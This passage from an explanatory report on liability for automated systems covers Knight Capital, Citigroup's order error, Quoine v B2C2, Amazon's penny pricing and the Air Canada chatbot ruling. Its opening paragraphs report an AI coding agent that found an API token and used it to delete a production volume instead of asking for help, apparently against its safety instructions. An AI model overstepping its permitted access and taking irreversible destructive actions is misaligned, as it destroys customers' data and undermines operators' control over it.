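The rental firms that were harmed had bought their service from PocketOS and had no say in its choice of Cursor or Railway, so it was reasonable for them to hold PocketOS responsible. Crane says in his defense that he paid for a leading model, wrote safety rules and didn't know what the token allowed. Those points help explain the mistake, but PocketOS still left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup of its own.

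Railway argues that its API received a valid token and carried out the command, as automated scripts rely on it to do. Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions. A provider can't easily tell a mistaken instruction from a deliberate one, which is a good reason to make deletion reversible. Deletion was already reversible in Railway's dashboard, and the company made it reversible in the API within days of the incident. Cooper says the improvements were already in development, but the earlier customer's loss had shown why they were urgent.

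The case against Cursor rests on its advertising. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", which weakens a possible defense that an authorized web request is hard to recognize as dangerous. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so these accounts don't include either company's defense.

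Anthropic developed the model that searched for a token and deleted a volume instead of asking for help. The company could argue that Cursor and PocketOS decided what the model could access and when it needed permission. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users require approval for particular actions, but Nolan reports that some programmers prefer fewer interruptions. The company's argument is reasonable about access, but it doesn't excuse a model that ignores an instruction it has understood. The agent's written apology alone can't establish that this happened.

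PocketOS and Railway bear the most responsibility because either could have prevented lasting data loss with ordinary measures that work even when a model behaves badly. Cursor's responsibility depends on whether its guardrails were switched on and what they were supposed to block, and Anthropic's depends on what instructions the model received. The companies' contracts and any insurance may divide the financial losses differently.

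## Knight Capital's erroneous orders and legally required trading limits

On August 1, 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, a New Jersey brokerage firm, made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company lost more than $460 million. Knight's software followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but federal law already required brokers to put hard limits on such systems and their chief executives to certify those limits every year.

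The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The account below follows the order unless another source is named.

### How an incomplete update activated old code

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For a customer who wanted 300 shares, the router might send three orders of 100 shares each, after which it had to stop sending orders for that customer's request.

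Knight's order router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the router had traded for a customer, and didn't test Power Peg afterward. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

In July 2012, Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors. The update reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code in the same update, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

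When trading began on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg. It processed 212 customer orders, each of which led to almost 19,000 trades on average, and the total rate was about 1,500 trades a second. In its press release, the SEC (2013) gives more than 4 million as the number of orders the router sent, but in its formal order it gives that figure as the number of completed trades.

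Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had pushed many prices in the wrong direction, so reversing the trades was expensive. Popper (2012) put the cost at about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

### Why nobody stopped the router

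Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building in an account that held trades the software could not match to a customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The monitoring program displayed positions without their limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Employees had to know the limit, notice that the account had exceeded it and work out where the trades came from.

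Knight's position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second, faster than any employee could have reacted. If software had blocked further orders once the unwanted position reached $100 million, the router would have stopped after about 40 seconds. Knight would have lost roughly $7 million, assuming the same loss rate of about 7% of the position.

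Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to find the problem while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code contained the fault, so those servers began sending unwanted orders too, even though going back to an earlier version is often the safest response to a failed update. Staff should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause.

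### What Rule 15c3-5 required

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through the broker's connection. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011, a year before Knight's loss.

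The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated, whether it judges them one at a time or over a short period. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent requirements would be a hard limit on each transaction and a cumulative cap.

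The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection can't supply its own limits, because it could then loosen them whenever they blocked its trades. The broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker run certain legal checks, but it remains responsible for those checks and may not hand over the financial limits.

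The broker must also keep a written description of its controls, review them at least once a year and fix any problems promptly. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight breached all of these duties.

| Duty | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed a limit for the whole firm | No automated limit, only a program that displayed positions after the trades |
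| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | No comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Manage the other risks of market access | No second check of new code and no procedure for shutting down a faulty system |
| Keep a written description of the controls | Incomplete and partly wrong |
| Review the controls regularly | Reviews did not consider what a router fault could do |
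| Have the chief executive certify compliance | The certificate did not say that the controls complied |

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

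The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The order was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, and it also covered breaches of short-selling rules. Knight had nearly failed, so it already had a strong incentive to improve its controls, and a fine of about 2.6% of the trading loss probably added little to it. Fines matter more for companies that lack the same controls but have not yet had such a loss.

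### What the chief executive certified

A chief executive can't approve 1,500 trades a second, so the rule makes the executive responsible for the limits on the software's trading. If an order goes wrong, the executive can't claim that it was someone else's job to make sure there was a limit, even though he never saw the order.

The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than saying that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, with a similar error, and they also believed they were certifying compliance.

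A better-worded certificate would not have prevented the loss. It would have stated falsely that Knight's controls complied, and the router would have behaved the same way. Knight's initial review had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, so it did not show the chief executive that a control was missing.

The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on the tests behind it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, refers to periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the annual certification. Before signing, a chief executive could ask to watch a test in which a copy of the router sends orders above the firm's limit. If the orders went through, he would know within five minutes that the limit did not work, a fault that Knight's reviews had failed to find in a year.

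The chief executive's responsibility under the rule also carried less personal risk than the term might suggest. The SEC brought this case against the company and did not penalize him. But his signature did establish who should have asked whether the controls worked, which is often hard to determine after an automated system fails.

### Who bore the loss

The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but canceled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). It canceled trades priced at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. For the stock with ticker CO, this meant trades at $3.22 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. If Knight bought CO shares at $3.20, about 29% above the opening price, the purchase stood.

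Most of the price changes were much smaller. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. These moves caused Knight heavy losses, but most were evidently too small for the NYSE to cancel the trades.

A narrow cancellation rule protects people on the other side of the trade. Suppose an investor sells Knight 100 shares for $1,100 and spends the money on another stock. If the exchange canceled the sale an hour later, she would get her old shares back but still owe $1,100 for the new ones. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Some traders got a windfall at Knight's expense, but others paid worse prices because of its orders, and the cancellations did not compensate them. Private contracts usually set no such percentage,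 so a court may have to decide whether a mistake undoes the sale, as it did in Quoine v B2C2.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million before tax. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* put this at about 30% of shareholders' equity, which a company can survive if its customers stay. But Knight's customers and trading partners lost confidence, and it began to run short of cash, according to American Banker's *Knight Capital Group gets friendly capital infusion*. In a report included in *Exhibit 99.1* of a Knight filing, the auditors expressed substantial doubt that the company could stay in business.

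Six financial firms, led by Jefferies, rescued Knight within a week by paying $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2012) lists 97.8 million existing shares, so conversion could reduce the old shareholders' stake to 27%. Those shareholders bore most of the cost of the mistake. In July 2013, Knight merged with Getco, one of the rescuers.

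### Citigroup's trading error of May 2022

Knight's router traded without human approval, but at Citigroup in London a person had to confirm the order, so the Citigroup case is a useful test of human approval. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated it.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on the morning of May 2, 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order was worth $444 billion.

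The trader then checked the wrong figure. One field on the screen normally displayed the total value, but a data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 per unit. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields had the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

A warning window opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that allowed it, and chose to override them. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second window, which showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

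| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| After the hard limits in the order system | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven orders | $189 billion |
| Still available for sale after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled the order | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's hard limits stopped over half of the order, but the value limit was $2 billion per stock, so an order covering 349 stocks could in theory reach $698 billion without breaking it. The London desk had no hard limit on an order's total value, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. London did have a warning for totals above $100 million, but because data was missing, it showed only a message that the system could not find the value.

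Citigroup lost $48 million and might have lost far more if the selling program hadn't been designed to spread the order over the whole day. That slow pace gave the trader 14 minutes to find the mistake, and in that time the program sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

After the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard limit of $4 billion on an order's total value. This limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it is about 69 times the intended sale, so an order ten times too large would pass. The trader was partly offsetting a client transaction of about $1.1 billion, and a check that compared the sale with that transaction would catch much smaller mistakes than the limit would.

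### Was the human approver an effective control?

The trader missed the error at two approval steps within a few minutes. The number of warnings can explain only the first miss. Reading all 711 messages at three seconds each would have taken more than half an hour, but the second window showed the total as a single figure. The trader had already seen the expected number on another screen and was probably no longer looking for a mistake.

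Routine warnings had also become easy to ignore. After an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader told the bank that a similar warning window appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says that the bank's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders had good reasons for overriding warnings on this system.

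The trader was confirming their own order, so the case is weaker evidence about independent reviewers. Two other teams were supposed to watch the orders, but neither alerted the trader. One team was on leave, and the colleague covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. While the bank itself was selling, that colleague's desk was calling around the bank and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent an email only 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order.

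The trader had missed the mistake despite two warnings on the screen, but found it while checking a junior colleague's work in a separate risk system. The trader expected the bank to have a position of about $1.1 billion on one side of the market and instead saw $800 million on the other side, with the gap growing quickly. The trader canceled the order within four minutes, after several attempts.

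One case can't show how often traders catch errors, because regulators' notices don't include orders that traders cancel at the warning screen. A bank can measure the catch rate by occasionally planting obvious errors in a training version of the order system. If traders override the warnings for 15 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate in the approval formula is 25%, and the bank shouldn't rely on the warning to stop a serious error.

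The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Together, the fines exceeded the bank's loss on the trades. The FCA started with 15% of the £480.8 million that desks using the system had earned since May 2013, when New York received the missing limit. It reduced that amount by 45% for mitigating factors, then by another 30% because Citigroup settled early. The fine therefore reflected all nine years without the limit, including the 14 minutes when the bank needed it.

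### What carries over to purchasing and pricing agents

Most of the controls that Knight and Citigroup lacked would also work outside share trading. The most useful one compares what the software does with what someone asked for. A purchasing system can reject any order that would take the total above what the employee requested. At Knight, the same check would have kept the software from trading more shares than each customer ordered.

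A pricing agent needs a different cumulative cap because it can lose money without spending any. If it mistakenly lists a $400 television for $40, and the shop's software pauses below-cost sales after ten units until a person confirms the price, the company loses at most $3,600. Companies should also set an end date for any temporary increase in a limit. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15% because markets were volatile, and the threshold was still 15% two years later.

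Companies also need to remove functions they no longer use. Knight's erroneous orders came from code the company had stopped using nine years earlier. When a company updates an agent, it should check that every copy has the new version and start with a few low-value orders. It should also let any employee on duty suspend the agent without first explaining the fault.

Other companies could easily copy the chief executive's certificate. A retailer could have its finance director sign a yearly statement listing each agent's limits and the date someone last tried to break them. The statement would be most useful for agents that no single department owns.

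Other protections depend on the stock market. An exchange has published rules for canceling extreme trades and can halt trading in a stock, while a supplier may insist that the company pay for everything its agent ordered. Knight could also quickly sell its unwanted shares for most of what they had cost, but a company whose agent orders $1 million of custom shelving may get almost nothing back. However, a supplier may agree to cancel an order it hasn't started, and a purchasing agent usually places far fewer orders per second than Knight's router did.

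Investors normally reach an exchange through a broker, and the law requires the broker to check their orders. An AI purchasing agent can commit a company by sending an email, without any intermediary checking the order. Card issuers play the most similar role to brokers, but they check only card payments. The company therefore has to create its own checkpoint, for instance by telling suppliers that it will honor only orders with a number from its ordering system and by letting the agent place orders only through that system.

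Rule 15c3-5 covers only brokers and dealers, so the SEC wouldn't investigate the retailer's finance director over a careless certificate. The board can partly make up for this by having an internal auditor, who doesn't report to the finance director, repeat some of the tests.

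## Quoine v B2C2 and the cost of mispriced automated sales

Exchange rules determined which of Knight Capital's bad trades stood, but most private contracts have no such rules. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading ruling on whether, without them, a company is bound by a price that its software accepted but no person would have. B2C2's trading program had sold about $15,000 of one cryptocurrency for about $3.7 million of another, and the court held that the sale was binding.

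### How the trades came about

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an online exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, placing standing orders so that users could always find someone to trade with. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company did about 98% of the market-making there. Its Quoter program copied prices from other exchanges and placed orders at similar rates.

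On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the Quoter program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody noticed, because the setting that should have triggered a warning was off, according to the trial judgment of the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019). Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran out.

Two customers, Pulsar and a Mr. Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly estimated the cost of buying it back at the prices on offer. On the night of April 19, with few orders left, the software calculated that their collateral was too small and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. Pulsar's first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal rate. As the cheaper offers ran out, the price climbed to 1 bitcoin. By 11:52 p.m., the cheapest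 offers left were B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the normal rate.

B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program written almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen. The program based its prices on the 20 best orders on each side of the market. It would have stopped working with no orders to read, so Boonen gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first set this price close to infinity, later lowered it to about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 settled on 10 bitcoin. He told the trial court that the fallback price had to be one B2C2 should not regret trading at, but low enough for an exchange to accept the order.

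The program had a size limit too, but it valued each order at B2C2's own benchmark of $50 per ether, regardless of the price it charged. The limit therefore capped how much ether B2C2 could sell, but not how much bitcoin it could receive. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the normal rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine* puts B2C2's profit at $3.7 million.

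Quoine's software took more than 3,000 bitcoin from Pulsar's account, which held only 13.5. If the software had checked the balance first, Pulsar could have spent at most those 13.5 bitcoin, worth about $16,000. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the reversal breached the contract

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this applied only to users, but the Singapore Court of Appeal found no exception for Quoine in the wording.

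Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website a month before the trades, which said Quoine might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users that the statement changed their terms. Four of the five judges added that it would not have helped anyway, because they read it as covering cases where the system produced a different price from the one the user intended, and both programs had used the prices they were supposed to use. The court also could not imply a general right to cancel abnormal trades, since that would contradict the written term.

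A company can avoid this problem cheaply by putting a cancellation right in the contract. Other exchanges already had such a right, and Quoine added one in September 2017. For example, a supply contract could let either side cancel within one business day if the price differs by more than 50% from the last agreed price.

According to the trial judge, the cancellation right was one of seven precautions that would probably have spared Quoine any liability. Another was a price range for forced purchases. If Quoine had capped the price at twice the normal rate, its software would have stopped buying at 0.08 bitcoin.

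### Why the other side's knowledge matters

Quoine's main defense was that its two customers had bought the ether by mistake. Singapore law recognizes two versions of this defense, one from the common law and one from equity, a body of rules courts developed to correct unfair results.

| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side must have known | It actually knew of the mistake, or ignored the obvious | It ought to have known |
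| Further requirement | None | Unconscionable conduct |
| Effect | The contract never existed | The mistaken party may cancel, if innocent third parties would not suffer |

The law requires that the other party knew of the mistake because otherwise anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming to have misunderstood it. Suppose a shop prices a $900 sofa at $600 by mistake. A buyer who takes this for a sale price can hold the shop to it. But if the buyer has just heard the manager say that the sofa costs $900, she knows the shop doesn't mean to offer it for $600, so she can't treat the label as a real offer.

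At common law, the mistake must also concern a term of the contract. In Smith v Hughes, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. If the parties had not made the age of the oats a term, he had to take them, even if the seller had noticed his error.

The majority in Singapore put Pulsar's mistake in the same category. Pulsar had ordered the exchange to buy at the best available price, and the exchange did so. Pulsar was wrong about how well the exchange would work, not about the terms of its order. The trial judge had treated this as a mistake about the price. The majority disagreed, but also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the rule in equity was wider.

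### Why the court looked to the programmer

No one at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Its program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same inputs. The majority reasoned that such a program only carries out its programmer's decisions, so the court should examine what the programmer, Boonen, knew.

The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* points out that the appeal court also considered what he knew from then until the contract was made. If Boonen had discovered Quoine's fault on April 18 and left his program running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost the case.

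The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in an unpredictable market. He thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The trial judge had called the price opportunistic but not sinister. The morning email did not help Quoine, because the contracts already existed by then and Boonen's surprise suggested that he had not planned for such a fault.

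Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to let software make contracts for them and had not negotiated a chance to review the result.

Quoine therefore owed B2C2 damages. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, whose price had risen sharply. The appeal court rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, but this did not affect the claim for breach of contract. Neither court decided whether Quoine could recover any of its loss from Pulsar or Mr. Tomita.

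The programmer rule can, awkwardly, favour companies with less careful programmers. B2C2 won partly because Boonen had not thought much about who would pay 10 bitcoin. A more careful programmer, who noted that only a broken exchange would fill such an order, would have given Quoine useful evidence. Failing to consider an obvious fact counts as knowledge only if the failure was deliberate.

### Judge Mance's dissent

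Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that Quoine had no contractual right to cancel and that the common-law defense failed, but he would have allowed the reversal in equity. He thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what was happening in the market that night, and that the only possible answer was that something had gone badly wrong.

Mance objected that the majority's test ignored the circumstances of the actual sale. It required Quoine to prove either that Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown or that he believed every possible trade at 10 bitcoin would result from a mistake. In an ordinary dispute over a mistake, a court considers market conditions at the time of the deal. Mance thought courts should still do so when both sides had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords".

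Mance gave the morning email much more weight than the majority did. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could quickly rule out a worldwide jump in the price of ether. He recognized a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades, and Mance considered it unconscionable to keep the profit after that.

Mance also argued that Quoine's carelessness should not decide the case, because the same fault could have occurred if a mechanical digger had cut a cable. Quoine could have written a better contract, but in his view the law of mistake exists partly to help people whose contracts do not cover what went wrong.

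The majority's rule does give traders more certainty, which matters when they quickly resell what they have bought. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin before the reversal. Suppose a trader resells 1,000 bitcoin at $1,200 each, and the price rises by 10% before a court orders the trader to return them. Replacing them costs the trader $120,000 more than it received. Mance answered that a court can refuse in equity to undo a contract when doing so would cause such harm, and nobody had argued that it would here.

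Mance's test gives the better result in this case, because no trader would knowingly pay 250 times the market rate. The test would be much harder to apply to a price 40% above the market, which might reflect a mistake, a shortage or an urgent need. Applying it to such prices would expose companies to lawsuits over ordinary bad bargains.

### What if no programmer foresaw the decision?

An AI agent may respond differently when the same situation recurs, and its developers do not decide in advance what it will do in a particular sale. The Singapore International Commercial Court left open how to establish knowledge when a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The appeal court's reasoning likewise depended on the programs being deterministic.

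Suppose a wholesaler's website lists a $400 projector at $4, and a retailer's purchasing agent orders 50 of them overnight. The wholesaler would lose $19,800 in revenue if it had to deliver. Whether it can refuse may depend on whose knowledge the court examines.

| Whose knowledge counts | Likely result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The sale stands | The developer knew nothing about projectors, so this defense would almost never work |
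| The employee who set up the agent | It depends on the instructions | "Buy at the lowest price" reveals no intention to exploit errors |
| The agent, judged by its log | The sale fails if the log calls the price a mistake | The agent may not record what led to its choice |
| A reasonable buyer who knew the facts, as Mance proposed | The sale fails | Less extreme prices are hard to judge |

In a comment on the trial judgment, the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik argued that a programmer can't realistically know of a future mistake. They warned that requiring knowledge at the time of the contract would let any company that used algorithms escape the doctrine. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee a type of mistake, not its details. This reasoning can be applied to Boonen, who chose a specific price for a specific situation, but not to the developer of a general model,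 who makes no decision about wholesale prices.

The second option fits the majority's reasoning best, because the judgment also mentions the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". If an employee tells an agent to search for prices at least 90% below normal and order before the seller notices, the employee clearly intends to exploit mistakes. Most instructions will reveal less about intent, so sellers would often lose.

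The agent's log could be better evidence. If the agent logged "probably a pricing error, order quickly" before the purchase, the retailer will struggle to argue that it knew nothing. A court would still have to decide whether to treat the log as the company's knowledge. The trial judge quoted a British judge's prediction that courts would learn to identify a robot's governing mind as they already do for corporations.

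Mance's test is the easiest to apply to an AI agent because it does not depend on anyone's earlier thoughts, but it comes from a dissent and does not bind Singapore's courts. Until a later ruling or a statute on automated contracts settles the question, a company can avoid the dispute by requiring the agent to ask a named employee before accepting any offer more than, say, 60% below the usual price. The company will occasionally miss a windfall, but it will also avoid some fake shops and misdescribed goods.

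### The penny sales on Amazon

In an ordinary online sale, the buyer usually sees the price, which makes it easier to prove that the buyer knew about an error. But the seller can still lose money if it ships the goods before noticing the mistake.

RepricerExpress, a software tool from Derry, Northern Ireland, automatically adjusted sellers' prices on Amazon to keep them competitive. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on December 12, 2014, a fault cut some prices on Amazon's British site to one penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). It affected more than 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*.

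Amazon told Business Insider that it had immediately canceled the "vast majority" of the orders, would charge sellers no fees on those, and was reviewing the small number it had already processed. But sellers told City A.M. that hundreds of orders were still going out from Amazon's warehouses (*Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p*).

Practical Ecommerce explained that sellers who used those warehouses were hit hardest because they did not necessarily review orders before dispatch. But some who shipped their own goods also lost money. The video games retailer Go2Games had already sent out £10,990.78 worth of stock. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) reported losses of up to $30,000 for some sellers. According to ABC7, the owner of a fancy dress company said penny orders kept arriving after she had asked Amazon to cancel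 them, and she feared bankruptcy.

Buyers whose orders Amazon canceled lost only a bargain. Sellers commonly cancel mispriced orders, and The Conversation notes that some send an explanation and a small gift. If the goods have already shipped, a seller could argue that anyone who bought a games console for a penny knew the price was a mistake. This argument worked in Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com, a 2005 Singapore case about an online pricing error, because the court found that each buyer had known about the error. But recovering £20 costumes from 500 people would probably cost a seller more than the costumes are worth, so in practice the seller bears the loss.

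The sellers could also seek compensation from RepricerExpress, which had advertised its service as "risk free and safe in every way". Its chief executive apologized, but the company would not comment on compensation. Some sellers joined together to hire a lawyer. Their chances depended largely on the liability clause in their RepricerExpress contracts, and it is unclear what that clause allowed. If it capped claims at a year's fees, and those fees were £600, for example, Go2Games could have recovered only about 5% of the value of the goods it shipped. Companies should read the liability clause before they let a supplier's software set their prices.

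An industry source quoted by EcommerceBytes advised sellers to choose software that never sends Amazon a price outside their chosen range, and to ship orders themselves so that they have time to check them. A minimum price helps, but if the pricing software enforces it, one fault can both set a wrong price and disable the minimum. A separate hard limit in the shipping system, which holds any order priced below cost, would still work if the pricing software failed.

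### Who usually bears the loss

Common-law countries differ on how much the other side must have known. The Singapore Court of Appeal surveyed foreign cases and found that English authorities, on balance, reject the separate defense in equity. But courts in British Columbia have canceled contracts when the other side merely ought to have known of the mistake and enforcing the deal would have been unfair.

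German law gives the mistaken party more help. Under sections 119 and 122 of the German Civil Code, a company that misstates its offer can usually withdraw it by acting promptly, even if the other side did not know about the error. It must then normally compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. A mistake in the reasons for a deal generally does not count, so the rule might not have helped Pulsar, whose orders were placed as designed.

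The table assumes that the contract contains no special cancellation right and that the company is bound by what its software agrees.

| Error | Who usually bears the loss | Why | Where legal systems differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pricing error | Nobody, if the seller cancels before shipping. Otherwise, often the company that made the error | A buyer who knew can't insist on the price, but recovering goods is expensive. If only software saw the price, Quoine makes the defense hard to prove | German law may allow withdrawal even if the buyer did not know |
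| Plausible but bad price | The company that agreed to it | The other side had no reason to suspect a mistake | Little difference for poor judgment. German law may help if the company misstated the price |
| Wrong quantity | The company that ordered, less what it can return or resell | An order for 200 cartridges instead of 20 may look normal to the seller | German law may allow withdrawal if the order misstated the quantity, but the buyer pays the seller's wasted costs |
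| Wrong supplier | The buyer | The supplier delivered what the agent ordered, and the buyer may still need to pay the right supplier | German law may help if the order went to the wrong company by a slip, but not if the agent chose badly |

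## The Air Canada chatbot ruling and liability for an agent's acts

Quoine v B2C2 concerned a sale between two programs, but companies can also lose money when a chatbot or AI agent gives a customer a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website's chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. California has since passed a law against a similar defense.

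### Why Air Canada had to pay

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But its reply also linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after the trip.

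Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. It argued before the tribunal, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, the argument would also have covered its human staff. The well-known claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions" is the tribunal's characterization of this argument.

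The tribunal called Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot said "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal then applied the test for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it.

| Requirement | What the tribunal found |
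|---|---|
| A duty of care | Air Canada was selling a service to Moffatt |
| A false or misleading statement | The airline's own policy page contradicted the chatbot |
| Carelessness | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| Loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

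Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares they paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.) The sum is small because only one passenger sued. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and if 10,000 passengers had each lost C$650, the airline would have owed C$6.5 million.

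### What the ruling leaves open

The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. The tribunal's ruling is not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out, so courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its passengers, but did not submit the relevant part, so the tribunal never considered whether those terms could have protected the airline.

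Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked either. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may or may not have used AI. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

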